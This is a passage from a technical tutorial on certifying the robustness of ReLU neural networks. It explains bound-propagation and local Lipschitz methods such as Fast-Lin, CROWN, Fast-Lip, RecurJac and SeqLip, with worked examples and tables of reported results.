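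First-layer limits are exact because a first-layer pre-activation is a linear function of the input. Second-layer limits can be too wide, as the margin $g$ shows if we treat it as a neuron in that layer. It equals the first output minus the second plus twice the third, and these outputs range over $[0.7, 2.3]$, $[0, 1.3]$ and $[0,0]$. Interval arithmetic puts $g$ between $0.7 - 1.3 = -0.6$ and $2.3$, while its real range over the ball is $[0.2, 1.8]$, so a neuron that is always on would count as unstable. No input gives $-0.6$, because $x_1 + x_2$ is lowest at $(0.6, 0.1)$ while $x_1 - x_2$ is highest at a different point, $(1.4, 0.1)$.

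The loss compounds with depth, even where no neuron is unstable. If all neurons are on, two layers act as the single matrix $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$, and the true half-widths are $|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}|\,r$. Interval arithmetic gives $|W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|\,r$, in which positive and negative paths can no longer cancel. Suppose each layer has $n$ neurons and all weights have size 1 and random signs. A typical entry of $|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}|$ is then around $\sqrt n$, while every entry of $|W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|$ is $n$, so each further layer loosens the bound by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$, or 32 for 1,024 neurons. This is only a rough guide, because trained weights are not random. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bound can be quite weak for networks in general, but they use it because suitable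 training can produce a network on which it is tight.

### Substituting back to the input

Cancellation survives if one keeps each neuron as a function of the input and takes the worst case only at the end. The obstacle is the unstable ReLU, which is not linear. Fast-Lin, the method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, propose, encloses it between two parallel lines:

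$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(z,0) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l) \qquad\text{for } l \le z \le u.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the ends of the interval, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Stable neurons don't need this relaxation, because an always-on neuron outputs its input unchanged and an always-off neuron outputs zero.

To bound a neuron from above, write its pre-activation as a weighted sum of the outputs one layer below. Replace every output that has a positive weight by its upper line and every output that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of pre-activations one layer down, hence of outputs two layers down, and the same step applies again until only the input is left. That gives a linear function $a\cdot x + t$ that lies above the neuron's pre-activation throughout the ball, and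 its maximum there is $a\cdot x_0 + t + R\|a\|_q$, where $q$ belongs to the dual norm. The lower limit comes from swapping the lines. In Fast-Lin, the coefficients $a$ for the neurons of layer $k$ are the rows of

$$W^{(k)}\hat D^{(k-1)}W^{(k-1)}\cdots \hat D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

which is the slope formula again, except that an unstable neuron has the fraction $u/(u-l)$ on the diagonal of $\hat D$ instead of 0 or 1. The fractions for one layer depend on that layer's limits, so the algorithm works upwards: exact limits for layer 1, then limits for layer 2 by substitution through layer 1, and so on. Weng and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter arrived at the same layer-by-layer procedure by a different route, through the duality theory of linear programs.

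In the example at radius 0.4, neuron 2 has $u/(u-l) = 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125$. Its weight in $g$ is $-1$, so the lower limit on $g$ uses its upper line:

$$g(x) \ge (x_1+x_2) - 0.8125\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.3) = 0.1875\,x_1 + 1.8125\,x_2 - 0.24375.$$

The right-hand side is 0.85 at $x_0$, and its coefficients have l1 norm 2, so over the ball it falls by at most 0.8. This leaves $g \ge 0.05$, enough to show that the imagined second-layer neuron is always on. (When the quantity is a margin, a positive lower limit already certifies the ball without any slope.)

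Nothing forces the two lines to be parallel. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a few months later, allows them different slopes, chosen neuron by neuron. For a ReLU, the lower line can be $sz$ with any $s$ from 0 to 1. The upper limit on $g$ in the example works out to $2.3 - 0.5s$, so $s=1$ is the best choice and gives exactly the true maximum:

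| Method, radius 0.4 | Lower limit on $g$ | Upper limit on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Parallel lines (Fast-Lin) | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Lower line with slope 1 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| True range | 0.2 | 1.8 |

A reasonable rule is to pick the lower line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the ReLU. That area is $\tfrac12\big(s\,l^2 + (1-s)\,u^2\big)$, so the best slope $s$ is 1 when $u > |l|$ and 0 when $u < |l|$. One can also treat $s$ as a parameter and optimize it for the bound at hand, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) mention in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They also describe interval arithmetic as the special case in which every line is horizontal, and horizontal lines carry no information about which way the input moved.

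### What the tighter limits cost

Interval arithmetic needs two matrix-vector products per layer, about twice the work of running the network. Back-substitution for all neurons of a layer multiplies whole matrices through every layer below. For $H$ layers of $n$ neurons, it takes roughly $H^2n^3/2$ multiplications, against $2Hn^2$ for intervals. Parallel lines reduce this work because the upper and lower limits then share their coefficients $a$ and differ only in the constant. CROWN has to compute two sets of coefficients. Zhang and colleagues still describe its speed as comparable to Fast-Lin's, with certified radii up to 26% larger. They report a running time of about a minute on one CPU core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

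Solving a linear program for every hidden neuron gives the tightest limits that the relaxation allows. Weng and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and compared it with a faster variant that takes the hidden neurons' limits from Fast-Lin and solves a linear program only for the output. For l-infinity perturbations and randomly chosen rival classes, the full version raised the average certified radius from 0.0241 to 0.0246 and took about 25 times as long. For l2 perturbations it raised the radius by a third. Tighter limits can't explain all of that gain, because the radius also rose by a fifth on a network with a single hidden layer, where Fast-Lin's limits are already exact over the ball.

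Even with back-substitution, the computed ranges get looser as networks get deeper. Each relaxed neuron widens the ranges in later layers, which makes more neurons there unstable, and relaxing those widens the ranges further. In *RecurJac*, Zhang and colleagues note that CROWN's bounds loosen from layer to layer. Weng and colleagues found that their local Lipschitz method, Fast-Lip, did poorly on deeper networks, and attributed this to neurons in the last few layers, which are likely to be unstable. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, going from one hidden layer to two cut Fast-Lip's average certified l-infinity radius from 0.025 to 0.012. The distance at which attacks succeeded rose slightly, from 0.129 to 0.148, so the network had not become easier to fool.

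### Choosing the radius

All these limits depend on $R$. A larger ball widens every range and makes more neurons unstable. This raises the slope bound $L(R)$, so for a given margin $m$, increasing $R$ lowers $m/L(R)$.

In the example, neuron 2 becomes unstable once $R$ exceeds 0.25, and neurons 1 and 3 once it exceeds 0.75. The first change does not raise the bound, since both slopes have norm 2. The second allows all eight patterns, though four of them occur in no region, because the limits do not reflect the fact that neurons 1 and 3 receive opposite inputs. The largest norm is 4 both among all eight patterns and among the four real ones, so here the extra patterns do not loosen the bound. With $m = 1$, the certified radius is 0.2 for a ball of radius 0.2, 0.5 (the true radius) for any ball of radius 0.5 to 0.75, and only 0.25 for a ball of radius 1.

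Binary search finds the crossing point. If $R\,L(R) < m$, the lemma covers the whole ball, and the search tries a larger one, which may give a better certificate. Otherwise it tries a smaller one. Weng and colleagues allow 15 steps in their experiments, enough to narrow the starting interval by a factor of about 30,000. The search can stop early because every radius it tries yields a valid certificate.

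Shi and colleagues measured how the bound grows on a network with three layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer and 16 inputs. The table compares their own method with RecurJac and with the product of the layers' norms, all for l-infinity:

| Radius of the ball | Shi and colleagues | RecurJac | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 33.02 |
| 0.05 | 16.00 | 16.17 | 33.02 |
| 0.1 | 17.45 | 20.25 | 33.02 |
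| 0.2 | 40.34 | 65.28 | 33.02 |

At radius 0.01, both local methods match the exact constant. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the bounds rise sharply. If the first column bounded the slope of a margin of 2, a ball of radius 0.1 would certify a radius of 0.1, but a ball of radius 0.2 would certify only about 0.05. Some of the increase comes from looseness in the bound, since splitting unstable neurons into cases for a minute lowered it from 40.34 to 32.70.

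At radius 0.2, both local methods, before any splitting, give worse bounds than the product of norms, which holds for all inputs and takes almost no computation. In the RecurJac experiments on larger networks, however, $L(R)$ levelled off as the ball grew, at a value orders of magnitude below the product of norms. That value covers the worst activation pattern, so it is also a global bound. The local bound and the product of norms are both valid, so a careful implementation computes both and keeps the smaller.

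The lemma charges the slope of the outermost part of the ball for the entire distance, which is wasteful. A perturbation that moves out from $x$ in a straight line is, at distance $t$, still inside the ball of radius $t$, where the slope is at most $L(t)$. RecurJac therefore replaces $R\,L(R)$ by an integral and certifies any $R$ with

$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt < m.$$

For the one-neuron margin $1 - 10\max(x-1, 0)$, the lemma certified a radius of at most 1 around $x=0$. Here $L(t)$ is 0 up to $t=1$ and 10 beyond, so the integral is $10(R-1)$ for $R \ge 1$, and the condition holds for every $R$ below 1.1, the true radius. In practice, Zhang and colleagues cut the distance into 30 slices and use the slope bound at the outer edge of each. The resulting sum is at least as large as the integral, so the certificate remains sound, but this requires computing 30 slope bounds instead of one.

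## How are slope ranges carried through the layers entry by entry?

Pre-activation bounds fix most diagonal entries in the slope formula. Each unstable neuron leaves one entry that may be 0 or 1, and a local Lipschitz bound must be at least the largest dual norm that any combination of these values produces. An efficient exact method is unlikely to exist because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, finding the largest l1 norm is as hard as Max-Cut, an NP-complete problem, even with one hidden layer.

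A single entry of the slope is much easier to handle than the norm. Fast methods therefore prove a lower limit $\underline J_k$ and an upper limit $\overline J_k$ for each entry $k$ of the margin's slope, valid at every point of the ball, and keep the larger absolute value:

$$M_k = \max\big(|\underline J_k|,\,|\overline J_k|\big).$$

Every slope $J$ in the ball satisfies $|J_k| \le M_k$ for each $k$, so $\|J\|_q \le \|M\|_q$, and we can take $L = \|M\|_q$ in the certificate lemma.

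### Fast-Lip with one hidden layer

Fast-Lip, the method that Weng and colleagues built on this idea, first runs Fast-Lin to find out which neurons are stable. It then splits each matrix $D$ into a part for the always-on neurons and a part for the unstable ones. Always-off neurons drop out. Let $v$ be the last layer's row for the predicted class minus its row for the rival, and let $W$ be the first weight matrix. With one hidden layer, entry $k$ of the slope is

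$$J_k = \sum_{i\ \text{always on}} v_iW_{ik} \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{unstable}} d_i\,v_iW_{ik}, \qquad d_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first sum is a constant, $C_k$. The second is largest when the neurons with a positive product $v_iW_{ik}$ are on and the others are off, and smallest when it is the other way round. Hence

$$C_k + \sum_{i\ \text{unstable}} \min(v_iW_{ik},0) \;\le\; J_k \;\le\; C_k + \sum_{i\ \text{unstable}} \max(v_iW_{ik},0).$$

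If the unstable neurons could switch independently of one another, both limits would be exact for that one entry.

In the three-neuron example at radius 0.4, neuron 1 is always on and contributes $(1,1)$, neuron 3 is always off, and neuron 2 is unstable and contributes $-d\,(1,-1)$. The slope is therefore $(1-d,\,1+d)$, with entries in $[0,1]$ and $[1,2]$. This gives $M = (1,2)$, whose l1 norm is 3, and a certified radius of $1/3$. The slopes of the two patterns, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, both have norm 2, but Fast-Lip gets 3 because it combines the largest first entry, from $(1,1)$, with the largest second entry, from $(0,2)$. The bound stays at 3 up to radius 0.75 and rises to 5 beyond that, where all three neurons are unstable. The largest radius Fast-Lip can certify for this input is therefore $1/3$, while the true radius is 0.5.

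How much this mixing loosens the bound depends on the norm. For l2 perturbations, with neuron 2 again the only unstable one, $M$ has length $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and the longest actual slope has length 2, so mixing loosens the bound less. For l1 perturbations, the dual norm is the largest single entry, so mixing entries from different slopes doesn't loosen the bound at all. This may be why Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lip certified larger radii than Fast-Lin for l1 perturbations on networks with one hidden layer, but not for l2 or l-infinity.

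They also describe a simpler bound, which adds up norms instead of entries. It is the norm of the always-on part plus $|v_i|$ times the norm of row $i$ of $W$ for every unstable neuron. In the example this gives $2 + 2 = 4$. By the triangle inequality, this bound is never smaller than the entrywise bound, because it ignores any cancellation between unstable neurons and the always-on part.

### Fast-Lip in deeper networks

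With more layers, Fast-Lip repeats the step. Suppose there are two hidden layers, and let $y_r$ be the slope of the margin with respect to the output of neuron $r$ in the first one. The one-layer formula, applied to $v$ and the second weight matrix, gives limits $p_r \le y_r \le q_r$. The slope with respect to the input is then

$$J_k = \sum_r y_r\,d_r\,W^{(1)}_{rk},$$

where $d_r$ is 1 for an always-on neuron, 0 for an always-off neuron and either for an unstable one. The upper limit takes the worst value of each term:

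$$\overline J_k = \sum_{r\ \text{always on}} \max\big(p_rW^{(1)}_{rk},\,q_rW^{(1)}_{rk}\big) \;+\; \sum_{r\ \text{unstable}} \max\big(0,\,p_rW^{(1)}_{rk},\,q_rW^{(1)}_{rk}\big).$$

The lower limit is computed the same way, with minima instead of maxima. The calculation is then repeated for each further layer, with the limits just computed replacing $p$ and $q$.

If every neuron is stable, $p_r$ equals $q_r$ throughout and the recursion gives the exact slope at any depth. This is better than interval arithmetic on the pre-activations, whose ranges widen even when no neuron switches. But once an unstable neuron widens the range of the $y_r$, the recursion treats them as independent, although they depend on the same neurons, and the ranges grow from layer to layer as in interval arithmetic. Because the recursion works back from the output, an unstable neuron in the last hidden layer widens the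 ranges first, and every remaining layer amplifies the effect.

The recursion can start at the output or the input. If it starts at the output, it carries one row of limits per rival class, and each row takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer. If it starts at the input, it carries a matrix with one column per input value, which for MNIST's 784 pixels takes 784 times as much work as a single row. Weng and colleagues therefore recommend starting at the output, although their printed pseudocode starts at the input.

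The direction also affects the bound. Consider a network with one input and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

- In the first hidden layer, neuron $a$ has input weight 1 and is always on. Neuron $b$ has input weight −2 and is unstable, with switch $t$.
- In the second, neuron $p$ is always on and neuron $q$ is unstable, with switch $s$. All weights into and out of this layer are 1.

The slope is $(1+s)(1-2t)$, which takes the values 1, 2, −1 and −2, so the best possible bound is 2. Working backward from the output, Fast-Lip computes that the slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$ both equal $1+s$ and lie in $[1,2]$. The path through $a$ contributes between 1 and 2 and the path through $b$ between −4 and 0, so the total range is $[-3,2]$. The value −3 would require $q$ to be off for one path and on for the other. Working forward from the input, Fast-Lip computes that $p$ and $q$ both have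 slope $1-2t$ with respect to the input, which lies in $[-1,1]$. The total range is then $[-2,2]$, which is exact. In other networks, the backward direction gives the tighter result.

### RecurJac

RecurJac removes much of this error by using the signs of the ranges. In the small network above, $1+s$ is at least 1, whatever $q$ does. The path through $b$ therefore always lowers the slope when $b$ is on, so the lower limit needs only $t=1$ and the upper limit only $t=0$. With $t=1$, the slope is

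$$(1+s) - 2(1+s) = -(1+s) \ge -2.$$

With $t=0$ it is $1+s \le 2$. RecurJac thus finds the exact range $[-2,2]$ while working back from the output.

In general, if the limits on $y_r$ show that it cannot change sign, then the sign of $y_rW^{(1)}_{rk}$ determines the worst setting of neuron $r$ for entry $k$. RecurJac fixes the neuron at that setting and multiplies the two neighbouring weight matrices together, with the fixed switches in between. The merged matrix for the upper limit has the entries

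$$\widehat W_{ik} = \sum_r W^{(2)}_{ir}\,\hat d_{rk}\,W^{(1)}_{rk},$$

where $\hat d_{rk}$ is the worst setting of neuron $r$ for entry $k$. What remains is a network with one layer fewer, and the algorithm can bound its slope in the same way. Positive and negative paths cancel inside $\widehat W$ before any worst case enters the calculation. For neurons whose $y_r$ may have either sign, RecurJac falls back on the interval $[p_r,q_r]$, as Fast-Lip does. Zhang and colleagues prove that the merged form is never looser than the interval where both apply.

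The algorithm needs extra computation because it goes through the later layers again each time it moves down a layer. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes at most $H$ times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network of $H$ layers.

For l-infinity perturbations, the signs also help bound the norm. If entry $k$ cannot be negative, its absolute value is $J_k$, and if it cannot be positive, its absolute value is $-J_k$. The sum of these absolute values is linear in the slope, and the same algorithm can bound it as a whole. Only entries of unknown sign need the separate worst case $M_k$.

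In the three-neuron example, both entries are non-negative at radius 0.4, so the l1 norm is $J_1+J_2$. Adding the two columns of the first weight matrix gives $(2,0,-2)$. Neuron 2 has coefficient zero, so its switching cannot change the norm. Neuron 3 is off, and neuron 1 contributes 2. The bound falls from 3 to 2 and holds for every ball up to radius 0.75, so the best certified radius rises from $1/3$ to 0.5, which is the true radius.

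### Smooth activations and max-pooling

RecurJac also works for smooth activations. The slope formula stays the same, except that each neuron's diagonal entry is the derivative $\sigma'(z)$ at its pre-activation $z$. This entry can take any value in a range determined by the bounds on $z$, rather than only 0 or 1.

For the sigmoid, $\sigma'(z)$ peaks at $1/4$ when $z=0$ and falls off symmetrically. If $z$ lies in $[-1,2]$, the derivative is at most $1/4$ and at least $\sigma'(2) \approx 0.105$, its value at the endpoint farther from zero. If the interval does not contain zero, the derivative's values at the two endpoints are its bounds. The same rule applies to tanh and arctan. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero, has a derivative of $\alpha$ or 1.

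The argument works only if the activation's derivative is bounded and never negative, because a negative derivative would reverse the sign of a path. One disadvantage of the sigmoid is that its derivative has a range of values whenever its input can vary, whereas a stable ReLU adds no uncertainty.

Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, also fits once one writes it with ReLUs:

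$$\max(h_1,h_2) = \max(h_1-h_2,0) + \max(h_2,0) - \max(-h_2,0).$$

Applying this to pairs reduces a group of $n$ values to its maximum in about $\log_2 n$ extra layers.

### How much RecurJac gains

Zhang and colleagues compared Lipschitz bounds on four networks, including a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network whose hidden layers range from 2,048 neurons down to 128. Fast-Lip applies to the three networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units. On those three, RecurJac's bounds were much smaller than Fast-Lip's for small l-infinity balls, in some cases by up to two orders of magnitude. They used one randomly chosen image per dataset for the comparison.

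On the CIFAR-10 network, one bound took 10.5 seconds on one CPU core, compared with 2.4 seconds for the older method, Fast-Lip (the paper prints "FastLin", which must be a misprint because Fast-Lin computes no Lipschitz bounds). That is about four times as long, well below the limit of ten times for ten layers. Two variants of RecurJac that start from the input took one hour and five hours. Their bounds were sometimes tighter, which makes sense because pre-activation bounds are tightest in the early layers, but the extra time is hard to justify for a network with thousands of inputs and ten outputs.

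The gain in certified radius is more modest. Zhang and colleagues measured it on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, averaging over 100 images with a randomly chosen rival class for each. Some of the networks were trained adversarially, with every training image first attacked using l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3.

| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
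| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.0237 | 0.0287 | 21% |
| 3 layers | adversarial | 0.1175 | 0.1375 | 17% |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.0188 | 0.0240 | 27% |
| 4 layers | adversarial | 0.0527 | 0.0860 | 63% |

Where $L(R)$ rises steeply, even a tenfold reduction in $L(R)$ at a given $R$ only slightly increases the value of $R$ at which $R\,L(R)$ reaches the margin.

Unlike a norm bound, the entrywise limits can show that a ball contains no stationary point of the score. If at least one entry of the slope keeps its sign throughout the ball, the slope is never zero there. Zhang and colleagues measured the radius within which this guarantee holds on leaky-ReLU networks of two to ten layers, using 500 images of the digit 1. For the two-layer network, it held for all inputs. The radius shrank steadily as they added layers. They interpret this as a sign that the best adversarial examples become harder to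 find in deeper networks. Some of the shrinkage may come from looser limits rather than actual stationary points.

### The slope as a second network

RecurJac keeps cancellation only where it knows a sign. Shi and colleagues keep some of it everywhere, by treating the calculation of the slope as a second network attached to the first. Backpropagation starts from the last weight matrix and moves down layer by layer:

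$$J^{(H)} = W^{(H)}, \qquad J^{(l)} = J^{(l+1)}D^{(l)}W^{(l)}.$$

$J^{(1)}$ is the slope with respect to the input, and a final step computes its norm. Shi and colleagues call this chain the backward graph. The original network, or forward graph, supplies the pre-activation bounds that determine which entries of $D^{(l)}$ are free. They bound the norm using the same back-substitution that CROWN uses to bound scores.

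Two kinds of nonlinear step need enclosing lines, and one is the absolute value in the l1 norm. If an entry lies in $[p,q]$, the straight line through $(p,|p|)$ and $(q,|q|)$ bounds its absolute value from above. When the entry's sign is known, this line coincides with the absolute value and the result is RecurJac's l-infinity step, so this method also obtains the bound 2 in the three-neuron example at radius 0.4. When the sign is unknown, RecurJac uses a horizontal line at height $\max(|p|,|q|)$. The two lines coincide if $|p|=|q|$; otherwise the horizontal line is higher except at one end, where they meet.

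The other nonlinear step is the product $d\,y$ of an unstable switch $d$ and a slope entry $y$ from the layer above. For a given $y$, the product lies between $\min(y,0)$ and $\max(y,0)$. If the sign of $y$ is known, these limits are simply 0 and $y$, which is RecurJac's rule again. If $p < 0 < q$, Shi and colleagues use the lines

$$\frac{|p|}{q-p}\,(y-q) \;\le\; d\,y \;\le\; \frac{q}{q-p}\,(y-p).$$

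The upper line joins the values 0 and $q$ that $\max(y,0)$ takes at the two ends of the interval, and the lower line joins the values $p$ and 0 of $\min(y,0)$. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is as tight at any point inside the interval. This is because the upper limit is convex and the lower limit is concave, so the tightest line enclosing each one passes through its end points. Both lines are therefore fixed, whereas CROWN can choose the slope of the lower line for the ReLU itself.

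RecurJac corresponds to the horizontal lines $p \le d\,y \le q$. If $y$ is between −1.5 and 1.5, for example, the sloping lines confine the product at $y=0$ to $[-0.75,\,0.75]$, while the horizontal lines confine it only to $[-1.5,\,1.5]$. The area between the sloping lines is $\tfrac12(q-p)^2$, always half the area between the horizontal ones. More importantly, the sloping lines still depend on $y$, so the substitution can continue upwards and let terms from different neurons cancel. Shi and colleagues show that their procedure becomes RecurJac if horizontal lines replace the sloping ones wherever the sign of $y$ is unknown. RecurJac uses horizontal lines even for always-on neurons, where the product equals $y$ and needs no approximation.

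The optimality proof applies to each product separately, not to the final bound. The substitution on the backward graph ends at $W^{(H)}$, a matrix of known numbers, and never includes the input. Like Fast-Lip and RecurJac, the method lets unstable neurons switch on or off freely.

### Splitting unstable neurons

To tighten a bound further, Shi and colleagues use branch and bound, a method from neural network verification. They choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron off and one with it on, leaving the other neurons' pre-activation bounds unchanged. Each case has one fewer unstable neuron, and the larger of the two bounds holds for the whole ball. The algorithm keeps a list of cases and repeatedly splits those with the largest bounds until no unstable neurons are left or time runs out. It can stop at any point because the largest bound on the list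 is always valid.

To choose which neuron to split, their rule estimates how much each split would help. It multiplies the area between the neuron's two lines by that area's weight in the final bound, then picks the neuron with the highest score.

In the three-neuron example, all three neurons are unstable at radius 0.8. The slope is $(d_1-d_2-2d_3,\;d_1+d_2-2d_3)$, with entries in $[-3,1]$ and $[-2,2]$. Sloping and horizontal lines both give a bound of 5, while the exact constant is 4.

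| Case | Ranges of the two entries | Horizontal lines | Sloping lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 off | $[-2,1]$, $[-2,1]$ | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 on | $[-3,0]$, $[-1,2]$ | 5 | 4 |

With neuron 2 on, the first entry is lowest when neuron 1 is off and neuron 3 is on. The second entry is then −1, whose absolute value is 1. The horizontal line still charges 2 for it, but the sloping line charges the correct value, so a single split makes the bound exact. (Splitting on neuron 3 would give 4 with either kind of line.)

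### Results on small networks

Shi and colleagues tested the method on small networks with 16 inputs and ten classes, trained on synthetic data. The bounds below are for l-infinity balls, apparently of radius 0.1. They gave their algorithm 60 seconds for splitting.

| Layers, neurons per hidden layer | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 32 | 29.25 | 15.45 | 16.00 | 15.42 |
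| 4 layers, 32 | 36.99 | 13.95 | 13.24 | 12.36 |
| 8 layers, 32 | 180.87 | 195.16 | 35.64 | 30.32 |
| 3 layers, 128 | 49.39 | 47.23 | 35.66 | 28.69 |

The sloping lines' advantage over RecurJac grows with depth. At eight layers, RecurJac's bound is looser than the product of norms, and the sloping lines give a bound less than a fifth as large as RecurJac's. On the two-layer network, though, RecurJac's bound is slightly tighter before splitting. In theory, the sloping lines should never give a looser bound than the horizontal ones when both use the same pre-activation bounds. The likely cause of the discrepancy is a difference between the two programs, but the paper does not discuss it.

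Without splitting, the new method took 2 to 22 seconds on these networks, and RecurJac took 17 to 42. The times depend on the implementations as much as on the algorithms, because the new method was written to run on a GPU.

Shi and colleagues used the signs of the slope's entries in a test on census data. They trained a four-layer network, with 512 neurons per hidden layer, to predict whether a person's income is high. For 100 test records, they varied one feature at a time over its full range and checked whether the slope for that feature stayed positive. If it does, raising the feature always raises the score for high income. Their method proved this for working hours in 98% of the records, for education in 58% and for age in 40%, compared with 95%, 55% and 32% for RecurJac. The gap is small here, perhaps because only one input varies at a time.

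### Results on image networks

The bounds for larger networks have improved considerably but are still far from useful. Shi and colleagues computed the following bounds without splitting and averaged them over 100 test images per dataset. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All the networks except the first are convolutional.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Their time |
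|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

RecurJac's program took 0.2 seconds on the first network but 115 seconds on the second, because it has to write each convolution as a full weight matrix. It could not handle the other four, so Shi and colleagues reproduced its horizontal lines in their own code. The improvement on the MNIST networks persists across training runs. Over five random initializations of the three-layer network, the average bound was 734 with a standard deviation of 64, while RecurJac's average was 1,154 with a standard deviation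 of 98.

Splitting substantially reduced the bound only for the smallest network, a three-layer MNIST network with 40 hidden neurons. Its bound fell from 688 to 397 in a minute. The convolutional MNIST network has almost 9,000 hidden neurons, too many for a minute of splitting to make much difference, and its bound fell only from 5,473 to 5,459.

The paper does not convert these bounds into certified radii. Dividing the margin by twice the bound gives a rough l-infinity radius, using the shortcut for whole score vectors. With a margin of 10, the certified radius after splitting would be at most 0.013 for the three-layer MNIST network and 0.0009 for the convolutional one. One step of brightness in an 8-bit image is $1/255$, or about 0.004, so the convolutional network's certificate would not cover a change of one step in every pixel. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius would be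 about 0.000005. These figures are somewhat pessimistic. The paper does not state the radius of the balls in these tests, and smaller balls would have smaller bounds. Bounding each margin separately would also help. But neither change is likely to increase the radius by the several orders of magnitude needed on the larger networks, all of which had ordinary training.

Shi and colleagues also note that the method does not yet scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers, such as a ResNet on ImageNet. They add that it is designed for the l-infinity norm, since it bounds each entry of the slope separately, and they expect its bounds to be much looser for l2.

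## How are layers combined through matrix norms and semidefinite programs?

For l2 perturbations, bounding each layer's matrix as a whole is more natural than bounding the slope entry by entry. The product of the layers' spectral norms gives a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, but it is usually far too large.

### Why the product of norms is too large

A matrix typically stretches only one direction by its full spectral norm. The product of spectral norms assumes that every layer stretches its input by this much, even when the previous layer cannot produce an output in that direction. For example, two layers without ReLUs, $A = \mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ followed by $B = \mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$, each have spectral norm 10, so the product is 100. But $BA$ is the identity, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row would give a product of $10^{20}$, and the true constant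 would still be 1.

The three-neuron example shows the same loss. For l-infinity perturbations, the norm of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, which is 2 for the first layer. The last layer's row $(1,-1,2)$ has norm 4. The product, 8, certifies a radius of 0.125, although the exact global constant is 4. The bound would be reached only if the three hidden neurons changed by 2, −2 and 2 at once. No input change does this, because neurons 1 and 3 receive opposite inputs, and the perturbation that moves neuron 1 by 2 leaves neuron 2 unchanged.

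### SeqLip

Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip, from 2018, tries to recover this loss by checking how well neighbouring layers line up. For each hidden layer $l$, let $u$ be the direction of the largest output that $W^{(l)}$ can produce, and $v$ the direction that $W^{(l+1)}$ stretches most, both of length 1. Between them sit the ReLUs, whose slopes $t_i$ lie between 0 and 1. The best alignment that any setting of these slopes allows is

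$$c_l = \max_{t_i \in [0,1]} \Big|\sum_i t_i\,u_i\,v_i\Big|.$$

If each matrix stretched only one direction, the bound for the two layers would shrink by the factor $c_l$. Real matrices stretch other directions too. In the form that Luo and colleagues give, each hidden layer therefore multiplies the product of norms by

$$\sqrt{(1-r_l-r_{l+1})\,c_l^2 + r_l + r_{l+1} + r_l r_{l+1}},$$

where $r_l$ is the second-largest singular value of $W^{(l)}$ divided by the largest. In the example, the l2 norms are 2 and $\sqrt6$, with product 4.90. Here $c = 0.577$, $r_1 = 0.707$ and $r_2 = 0$, so the factor is 0.897 and the bound falls to 4.39. The exact global constant for l2 is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

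If $u$ and $v$ were independent random directions, $c_l$ would approach $1/\pi$ in wide layers. About half the products $u_iv_i$ would be positive, and the ReLUs can keep those and drop the rest. This suggests dividing the product of norms by $\pi$ once per hidden layer, or by about 30,000 in total for a ten-layer network. But the estimate also requires the ratios $r_l$ to be negligible. With $c_l = 1/\pi$ and equal ratios, the correction factor is below 1 only if the second singular value is less than about 41% of the first. Luo and colleagues also note that the singular vectors of trained networks are not independent across layers.

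The formula above is a sound global bound because $c_l$ is easy to compute exactly by adding up either all the positive products or all the negative ones. SeqLip looks for the ReLU slopes that maximize the norm of the whole product between two layers. This gives a tighter bound, but the number of slope combinations grows exponentially with the layer's width, so SeqLip has to use a greedy search for larger networks. This search can miss the maximum and return a number too small to be a valid upper bound. Dividing by $\pi$ does not guarantee a valid bound either.

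### Deleting the neurons that stay off

SeqLip has to allow for every input, so any neuron might be on. Inside a small ball, many neurons stay off, and they cannot pass on a change. Huang and colleagues build a local bound from this fact. Let $E^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 0 for every neuron in layer $l$ that is always off in the ball and a 1 for every other neuron. Since an always-off neuron has a 0 in the activation pattern anyway, $D^{(l)} = E^{(l)}D^{(l)}E^{(l)}$ throughout the ball. Putting this into the slope formula, and using the fact that $D^{(l)}$ never lengthens a vector, gives

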